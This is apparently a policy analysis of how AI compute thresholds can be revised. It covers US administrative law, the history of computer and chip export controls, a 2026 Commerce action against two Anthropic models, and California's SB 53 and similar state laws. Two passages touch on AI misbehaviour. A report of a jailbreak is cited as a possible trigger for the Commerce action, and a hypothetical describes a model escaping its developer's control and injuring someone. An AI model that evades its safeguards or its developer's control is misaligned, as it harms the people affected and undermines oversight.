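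The major questions doctrine may be weakening. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court Justices held that an emergency-powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine, while the other three used ordinary statutory interpretation. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Ronald Levin argues that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, partly because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the three who relied on it, treats it as a form of ordinary interpretation.

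The same three Justices noted that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it usually caps their size and duration. Congress could likewise let an agency move a compute threshold only within a stated range, which would make it hard to argue that the agency's power is unlimited. But the range would also go out of date. If the right threshold falls six-fold each year, it will fall by a factor of 100 in about two and a half years.

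### How much power Congress can give away

The non-delegation doctrine limits the power Congress may give an agency, even when the clause granting it is clearly written. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. According to Elrod, the Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for lacking one.

*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) is the closest precedent for a compute threshold. It arose from the EPA's 1997 revision of air-quality limits, including the one for ozone. Congress had told the EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. An appeals court objected that the EPA's reading of this instruction gave no principle for deciding how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress did not have to specify how much was too much. The EPA eventually won, but only after five years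 of litigation, which ended in 2002.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. The Federal Communications Commission resets the rate every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress should at least have capped the total, but six Justices disagreed, because the statute required the Commission to raise what was "sufficient" for purposes described in the statute. An AI statute could probably satisfy this test by naming the harms it is meant to prevent.

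Three Justices argued for a stricter rule in a 2019 dissent, under which Congress must make the policy choices itself and may leave only fact-finding to an agency. Under that rule, "the agency shall define covered models" would probably be unconstitutional. A clause requiring the agency to set the threshold at the level where tested models first show a named capability would be more likely to survive. Adler (2024), in *The Delegation Doctrine*, thought a revival of the nondelegation doctrine might be as far off as ever, and *Consumers' Research* supported that view a year later. The analysis is much the same whether the agency raises or lowers the threshold.

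### Challenges that arrive years later

Under *Corner Post*, the debit-card case, the usual six-year limit for suing a federal agency starts when the plaintiff is injured. A developer whose models first crossed a 2027 threshold in 2035 could therefore still challenge the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court’s Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) notes that late challengers can lose, and that an earlier ruling upholding the rule would at least carry persuasive weight against them.

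Late challenges threaten a frequently revised threshold less than they threaten the parts of the rule that stay the same, such as the definition of training compute or the method for calculating each new threshold. An agency that revises the threshold every year or two will usually have replaced it before a late challenge gets far, and a threshold that stayed the same for six years would be useless by the end anyway. But a court that struck down the method could undo every threshold based on it.

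Congress can prevent most of this when it writes the statute. The Clean Air Act generally gives challengers 60 days after a rule is published to contest it in court, and stops companies from raising objections in a later enforcement case that they could have raised within those 60 days.

### Disapproval by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send their new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution if the Senate acts within a limited period. The president can veto it, and presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules. Congress had cancelled only 20 rules under the Act by the end of 2024, almost always in the first year after the White House changed parties.

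A new Congress can also cancel rules finished in the last few months of the old one. If the Commerce Department had finished its AI reporting rule in December 2024, Congress could have canceled it in 2025. Raising or lowering a threshold can be risky, since a new majority may dislike a higher one as a favor to industry or a lower one as a burden.

If Congress cancels a revised threshold, the old one returns, and the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. Courts have hardly ever had to decide what "substantially the same" means. If Congress cancels a cut from 10^26 to 10^25, a later cut to 3 × 10^25 might count as substantially the same. A second cut to 10^25 might also count, even three years later, when the evidence for it would be much stronger.

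The Securities and Exchange Commission had this problem after Congress canceled its rule on payments by oil and mining companies to governments in February 2017. A separate statute still required such a rule, and the Commission took until December 2020 to issue one that was sufficiently different. An AI agency with a legal duty to keep its threshold current could end up in the same position.

### Ranking the risks under an express delegation

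The ranking below is a judgment based on a few cases, and it assumes that Congress has expressly given an agency power to change the threshold. Inadequate explanation comes first because the agency has to guard against it in every revision, whether or not anyone sues. Congressional disapproval is much rarer but can block a revised threshold for years.

| Ground | Riskier direction | Delay or risk it adds |
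|---|---|---|
| 1. Inadequate explanation | Lowering | Months of preparation each time, and a real chance of losing the number a year or more after it takes effect |
| 2. Congressional disapproval | Depends on who holds power | Small in most years, high when the White House changes parties |
| 3. A proxy that no longer fits the statute | Lowering | Low if Congress chose compute itself, otherwise rising as the threshold ages |
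| 4. Late challenges | Lowering | Low for the number, higher for the method behind it |
| 5. Major questions | Lowering | Low unless the change covers far more developers or makes them seek permission |
| 6. Non-delegation | Neither | Very low unless the Supreme Court adopts a stricter test |

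## What happened when US export controls skipped ordinary rulemaking?

Export controls show how fast an American agency revises technical limits when it doesn't have to follow ordinary rulemaking. The Commerce Department has used them to restrict exports of computers, chips and AI models, usually without asking for public comments first and with little risk that a court would overrule it. It has sometimes changed a limit within weeks, but it has also taken more than a year to fix one that a company was openly designing around.

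### The exemption

American companies need a license to export certain civilian goods and technologies that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which ones and lists them in the Export Administration Regulations. It now does so under the Export Controls Act of 2018. One section of that act, titled *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code, exempts nearly everything done under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on notice and comment and on judicial review.

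A company therefore can't ordinarily ask a court to strike down a new limit as arbitrary or capricious. It can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or went beyond the act altogether, but those claims are much harder to win. The president has to notify two congressional committees and give reasons before amending the regulations, but the section sets no waiting period.

The previous export law had much the same exemption. But Congress added, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that it wanted new controls published as proposals for comment wherever practicable. The 2018 section contains no such statement.

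There are practical reasons for the exemption. If the government announced a stricter limit months before it took effect, foreign buyers could stock up. The evidence for a limit may also be secret.

### Computer limits from 1992 to 2006

In the 1990s the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. MTOPS measures a machine's speed, whereas an AI threshold counts all the operations in a training run. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the export limit rose. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the figures below for 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in "Tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia and India.

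| Date | Limit above which an exporter needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last five increases came within 30 months, about one every seven and a half months. That is close to the seven months an AI threshold would last before needing revision, given six-fold annual drift and a three-fold tolerance.

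All of these changes raised the limit, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1999), Podesta said that by that fall people would be able to mail-order a laptop that exceeded the existing limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. Commerce Secretary William Daley held up a PlayStation and said it would also need controlling unless the limits changed. The administration estimated that keeping the existing limits could cost American companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years.

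By then Congress had slowed the process down. American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear-weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997, the defense authorization act for 1998 required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of several departments objected within 10 days, the sale needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but the new level took effect only six months after Congress received a report justifying it.

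When President Clinton raised the limits in July 1999, the civilian limit changed immediately, but the military and notification levels could not change until February 2000. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in between, counted as a supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that Apple could not freely sell it in about 50 countries until the higher level took effect.

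In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) asked Congress to cut the wait to one month. At a hearing the following May, Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, asked at what point a shorter period would in effect end congressional oversight (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). Congress settled on 60 days that October (*50 U.S.C. § 4604*). The next threshold increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, took effect in March 2002, two months after President George W. Bush announced it.

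Officials also coped with the delay by setting limits for machines that weren't on sale yet. Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate hearing that the limits announced in July 1999 roughly matched computers with four and eight Intel processors due on the market a year later. Setting the limits ahead of the trend kept them current for longer. But the forecast came from the manufacturers, who wanted higher limits, and Johnson objected that the government was loosening controls based on expected sales instead of actual ones.

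### Reasons that nobody could enforce

Congress required each of the president's reports to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, every military use they might have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate, but the new limits took effect anyway. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that two reports from that year covered only selected military uses and omitted how specific uses would affect national security.

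The same thing happened six years later. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern since 2002, under extensive conditions. A new limit removed the license requirement and the conditions for all but one of them, and the president's report omitted this. The Defense Department replied that computers changed too fast for anyone to analyze every military use. That is a fair complaint about the statute, but GAO noted that the administration had not asked Congress to change it.

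If the Administrative Procedure Act had applied, reasoning this weak could have led a court to restore the old limit, but GAO could only issue another report.

### Replacing MTOPS

While the government was raising the limit every few months, it was also measuring the wrong thing. The limit applied to single machines, but buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO found that by 2000 people had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the license limit for a single machine was 28,000. Raising the limit did nothing about this, and lowering it would not have helped unless it went low enough to control ordinary PCs.

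A study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was a poor measure. GAO recommended a panel of experts in 2000, and Commerce convened one in 2004. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which gives more weight to the special processors in high-end machines. The president set a limit of 0.75 "weighted teraflops" in February 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new metric into the regulations that April.

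The last stage, from international agreement to binding rule, took under five months, but the whole change took more than ten years. The exemption from notice and comment did little to shorten the earlier stages. The legality of the new metric was also in some doubt, because the 1997 statute let the president set only a new "composite theoretical performance level", the quantity measured in MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the new metric might need Congress's approval. The administration sent Congress the usual report and went ahead.

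AI thresholds may face a similar delay. Distillation and reinforcement learning are weakening the link between training compute and capability, much as clusters weakened the link between a single computer's speed and what a buyer could do. An agency could revise a compute threshold quickly and still take years to agree on a measure to replace compute.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The computer limits mostly show how quickly the government could loosen a rule. The chip controls are a better guide to what might happen when a compute threshold needs to be lowered, because the government was trying to tighten them against a company that wanted to keep selling.

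According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the government sent the chip companies Nvidia and AMD notices restricting their exports in late August 2022. On October 7, BIS issued general limits as an interim final rule. A chip needed a license for export to China if its processing speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and a slow connection delays them all.

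The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia left the processing speed of its A100 unchanged, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and named the result the A800. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that production began in the third quarter of 2022, so the replacement was ready at about the same time as the rule. Nvidia later did the same with its more powerful H100, which became the H800. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimated that hundreds of thousands of the two chips were shipped to China.

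BIS announced the correction on October 17, 2023. It kept the threshold of 4,800 for what it now called "total processing performance" and dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and wired them together. According to Export Compliance Daily, a second, lower band of controls covered chips with a performance of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, as well as chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

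The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was again an interim final rule. It took effect on November 17, 2023, just over 13 months after the first. That is longer than the 10 months estimated earlier for a fast ordinary rulemaking, even though BIS did not have to publish a proposal, wait for comments or prepare for a lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS did use some of the time to consider comments it had chosen to invite on the first rule.

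If an AI threshold drifts six-fold a year, a 13-month lag would stay within a ten-fold tolerance but far exceed a three-fold one. Drift is gradual, however, whereas Nvidia deliberately designed the A800 to fall under a published limit. It did so within weeks, and BIS took a year to close the gap.

*All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, read the new rule as a warning to chip companies against designing for the Chinese market, because the rules would be updated to cover their chips. Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the lower limit of 2,400.

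Developers could respond to a compute threshold in the same way, by stopping a training run just short of it or by getting more of a model's ability from methods that need less compute. Heim and Koessler point out that staying under the threshold produces a worse model. Nvidia's A800 was likewise worse than its A100, but it was still good enough to sell in the hundreds of thousands.

### The AI diffusion rule

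In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models themselves. Its "AI diffusion rule" mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Weights are the learned numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run a model.

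The rule exempted models whose developers had openly published the weights, as well as any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption expanded automatically as published models improved. Stopping a foreign buyer from getting an unpublished model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one for free. Officials had made the same argument in 1999 about computers that anyone could buy.

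This exception needed no revision procedure, since a new published model would change the rule's coverage on the day it came out. But it could only remove models from control, so it could not have corrected a threshold that was too high. It also let whoever published the best model, including Chinese developers, partly determine what an American rule covered. And someone would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, which is harder than counting operations. The Defense Department had objected to something similar in 1999, when its deputy secretary, John Hamre, opposed tying computer limits automatically to the market because he wanted people to judge what each change meant for security.

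On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. As a result, nobody learned how well the rule would have worked. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the administration promised a replacement but did not make clear what form it would take or when it would arrive.

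Commerce used the same figure of 10^26 in the diffusion rule as in the reporting rule it had proposed in September 2024, under the same president. The reporting rule went through notice and comment and never became final, while the diffusion rule was exempt and went straight into the regulations. But the exemption also made the diffusion rule easy to abandon, because an announcement was enough to stop enforcement without another round of notice and comment.

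### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Commerce went further on June 12, 2026, this time without any threshold. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a license for something the regulations don't list. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic, which had already released Fable widely, took both models offline the same day, as the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

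The diffusion rule had covered the export of a model's weights, but Lutnick's letter covered the mere use of a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that this was unprecedented and raised doubts about whether export law reaches that far.

Commerce then lifted the controls in two steps. In late June, Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else and described the arrangement as part of an ad hoc regime. A few days later Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security problems and deal with them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

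It is hard to say exactly what Anthropic had done to trigger the letter, because the government did not publish it and the explanations differ:

- Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy and found no basis given for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
- Reuters also saw a copy. In its account, carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.
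- A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about vulnerabilities, as reported by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed to a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

These accounts may all be partly true. Lutnick could have named a general risk without giving evidence for it, and a jailbreak would make misuse by a foreign service easier. But another developer could not work out from these accounts which of its own models needed a license. A threshold of 10^26, however crude, would at least have made that possible.

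### A voluntary framework and its critics

Earlier that June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced models. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that it was not intended to create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not have created one anyway, because it relied on no statute that would allow such a requirement and courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

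Lutnick's letter showed that the government could get the same result another way. By late June, American developers knew that Commerce could take a model off the market in a day. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration.

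The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It says the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Developers of "covered frontier models" therefore had to deal with a definition that outsiders could not read or criticize as out of date. Transformer objected that the government had acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and that its poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

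Courts offer less protection here than Just Security's argument about the executive order might suggest. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export laws, but it could not have brought the usual claim that Lutnick had reasoned badly or ignored the evidence. The models were also available again before a court was likely to reach a final decision. And a company has good reason not to sue a department whose goodwill it will need for its next model.

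Congress knew little more. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18, had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts to reconstruct the legal basis for the action. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so the duty to notify two committees in advance probably didn't apply. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

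### The case for acting first

There are still good arguments for the exemption. If testers discover that a released model can do serious damage, even the fastest rulemaking would leave it available for months. Commerce got both models offline within a day and later obtained security commitments from Anthropic, and the disruption lasted less than three weeks. Supporters can reasonably doubt that any ordinary procedure would have done better.

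Naming particular models also avoids relying on training compute, which can be a bad proxy for what a model does. Fable and Mythos may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case a law with that threshold would not have covered them. An official who can act on what a model does, instead of how it was trained, doesn't have to wait for a threshold to be revised.

Defenders of the chip rules can point out that a slow correction is better than none. The first rule did block legal sales of the A100 and H100 themselves to China. BIS invited comments on that rule and used them when it wrote the second. If BIS had had to propose the first rule before issuing it, Chinese companies could have used the comment period to buy the chips that the rule would restrict.

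These arguments are strongest for emergencies and for limits that buyers would rush to purchase ahead of. They are weaker for routine updates to a threshold, where the slow part has been noticing the problem and agreeing on an answer. They also don't justify keeping the criteria secret. The 1997 law on computer exports covered machines that could help design nuclear weapons, yet it required the president to justify every new limit in an unclassified report, with a classified supplement if necessary.

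## Why did US states keep the threshold in statute?

California's legislators twice drafted a bill that let a state body change the threshold by regulation. The law they passed in 2025, SB 53, keeps the number in statute and lets a state department recommend changes. The switch came out of negotiations, and the legislative papers contain little explanation beyond the need to satisfy opponents. The 10^26 figure can therefore change only through a new act, which would probably not take effect before 2028.

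### From yearly regulations to yearly advice

The first bill was SB 1047, which both houses of the California Legislature passed in August 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million at average cloud prices. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to reset the compute figure every year by regulation, along with a second threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, would have had to approve each regulation. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it acted.

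The agency's power was limited because the statute fixed the $100 million cost test and adjusted it only for inflation. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million, which would make the cost test already harder to meet than the compute test. On that estimate, the agency could have cut the compute threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models trained from scratch. Cloud prices may have been higher than their estimate, which would have left some room to extend coverage, but that room would have shrunk as computing got cheaper.

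Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which recommended in June 2025 that the state have ways to update its threshold values and to replace the metrics.

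SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, at first followed that advice. The July 2025 version covered any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and let the Attorney General redefine the term by regulation from 2027. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the new definition could have used model capabilities instead of compute. But it could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers also posed a catastrophic risk, he could only report this to the Legislature, and covering them would require a new law.

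In early September, amendments took the power away from the Attorney General and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the definition | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| What they can change | Two compute thresholds | The whole definition, within limits | Anything |
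| Models or developers the definition should cover | Models with a significant risk of causing critical harm | Well-resourced developers at the frontier | Models and developers at the frontier |

SB 1047 targeted a level of risk, which calls for a threshold that falls over time, whereas SB 53 targets frontier models.

### The reasons on record

The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives one reason for removing the Attorney General's power, "to address opposition concerns", and gives the same reason for many other changes. The amendments also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue test for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

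Wiener told the committee that the Attorney General would no longer issue regulations, but didn't say why, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders, including the governor's administration.

The opponents had been more explicit in a letter that the committee reproduced in July. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argued that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covers. They called this a major policy decision for the Legislature and warned against giving it to a body without expertise in the subject. They also noted that the bill allowed yearly regulations but didn't require them, so the Attorney General could have waited five years. They suggested that a yearly review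 by a legislative committee might keep the definition more current.

Calling the authority "unfettered" was an exaggeration, because the bill listed criteria for the Attorney General to weigh and excluded smaller developers. The same letter also called the power too narrow because it tied updates to the developer's size rather than the model's risk. But the point about expertise was fair. SB 1047 had addressed it by creating a specialist board, which SB 53 left out.

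Money may also have played a part. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff for its work under the bill. The department said it could not absorb the cost. But the estimate listed incident reports, investigations and enforcement, and did not mention regulations on who counts as a large developer.

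The Legislature did accept some delegation. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate, by regulation, a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for California's own. This can spare developers some duplicate paperwork, but the office can't use the power to extend the law to anyone else.

### The Department of Technology's review

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a distilled model's teacher.

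A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute on it. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model therefore shouldn't count, because it hasn't used 10^26 operations itself. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

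By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these three definitions. It has to weigh:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them;
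- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The committee thought the Department might recommend criteria based on capabilities. But the last three factors favor compute over a capability test, which nobody can run on a model that doesn't exist yet. The Department could still recommend a capability test, but it would have to explain why better targeting justified the loss of predictability.

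The California Department of Technology invited public comment through an online form. It said it would review only input that arrived before June 1, 2026, and asked people not to include confidential or proprietary information. Many developers treat the amount of compute they use as a secret, so the form was a poor way to learn it. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations came six months after the deadline. The Department can still consider it, because the statute requires the Department to assess recent evidence and doesn't limit that evidence to public submissions.

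California keeps a public register of the reports that state agencies must file. In August 2026, the entry for this report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed a due date of January 1, 2027 and no report filed.

### How soon the number could change

The Department's report changes nothing by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the Legislature has to adopt any update. SB 53 sets no deadline for legislators to respond, and they can ignore the report.

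The quickest route is an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of each house. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the 80-member Assembly and 29 to 8 in the 40-member Senate, both above two-thirds, so that margin could be within reach. The Legislature can also move fast at the end of a session. SB 53 received its last major amendments on September 5, and Newsom signed it 24 days later. A bill introduced in January would start more slowly, because committees ordinarily can't hear a new bill for 30 days. If legislators introduced one as soon as they received the report and treated it as urgent, a new definition might take effect in about April 2027.

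An ordinary bill is more likely. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, and California statutes usually take effect on the following January 1. On that timetable, a bill introduced in early 2027 would change the definition on January 1, 2028. A veto or a stalled bill would add at least a year.

The table counts from June 1, 2026, when public input closed, and again assumes six-fold annual drift.

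| Route | New definition in force | Time since input closed | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency statute | About April 2027 | 10 months | 4.5-fold |
| Ordinary bill, first attempt | January 2028 | 19 months | 17-fold |
| Ordinary bill, one year late | January 2029 | 31 months | 100-fold |

If a ten-fold error is tolerable, only the urgency statute would take effect in time, within 15 months. The drift is a little slower if the threshold has to follow the size of the largest training runs, as SB 53's stated aim might suggest, but a 19-month delay would still produce an 11-fold error. These figures also exclude how wrong the threshold already was in June 2026.

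The most likely result of the first report may well be no change, because the Department could conclude that the evidence on whether to raise or lower the threshold is mixed.

### When leading models fall below 10^26

Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and releases a much more capable one in 2027 that took only 6 × 10^25. The old model still makes the company a frontier developer, because the definition has no expiry date. But the new model is not a frontier model, and most of SB 53's duties concern frontier models.

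| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | No, the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
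| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, though the law encourages it |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Yes, according to Wiener |

The company would have to keep a framework for its old model but could release the better one without the required paperwork. If the new model escaped the company's control and injured someone, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. Whistleblower protection is the main exception. Wiener told the hearing that it also applies to smaller models, so an employee who handles safety risks could still warn the state.

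A second company that had never trained a model above 10^26 would have no duties, however capable its models were and however much it earned. The $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. But either company would gain duties as soon as it began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26.

Anthropic looks more like the first company than the second, since Kaplan's disclosure covered only most of its models. It also supported SB 53 and told the committee that it already followed many of these practices, so it may well publish the same documents anyway. But the state could no longer enforce them for those models, and a less careful developer could stop publishing them.

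The gap also affects the next revision. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. If the most capable models are below the threshold, the state stops receiving reports on the models that would show the threshold is too high.

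### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers who had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It gave no agency the power to adjust that definition, and in July the California committee contrasted this with its own bill. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test and brought the act much closer to SB 53.

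Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* shows that it uses the same two numbers as California. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin only in January 2028. By then the 10^26 figure, which dates from President Biden's October 2023 order, will be more than four years old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls six-fold each year, a threshold that was right for that capability in October 2023 would be over 1,000 times too high.

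SB 3312, another Illinois bill titled the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have copied California's review by directing a state technology department to recommend updates to the definitions. The Senate sent it back to committee in May 2026.

A general power to write rules under either state's act would probably not let an agency change the 10^26 threshold. The US Supreme Court's ruling against the EPA's greenhouse-gas threshold doesn't bind state courts on state law, but many of those courts would reason the same way.

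Matching laws make compliance easier, since a developer can check one number for all three states. They also make each state more reluctant to change its threshold first. If California lowered its threshold alone, developers between the old and new levels would face duties only there, and could threaten to withhold their models from Californians. A coordinated change would need approval from three legislatures and three governors.

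### Legislators or an agency

Keeping the number in statute has advantages. Voters can remove legislators who set a threshold that covers too many companies or too few, and developers can plan a training run knowing that the number won't change without a public vote in the legislature. A legislature can also replace compute with another measure and lighten the duties to match, which an agency with power over only the number couldn't do. A court struck down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's mortgage threshold because the agency had explained it badly, but courts can't strike down a statute for that reason.

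California's choice of the Attorney General to update the threshold also posed a problem, because the same office would have enforced SB 53 in court. Developers could reasonably worry that the Attorney General could widen the law's coverage before bringing a case.

An outdated threshold may be easier to tolerate in SB 53 because the law's requirements are mild. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But a transparency law still has to specify whom it covers, and SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is as rigid as any detailed rule.

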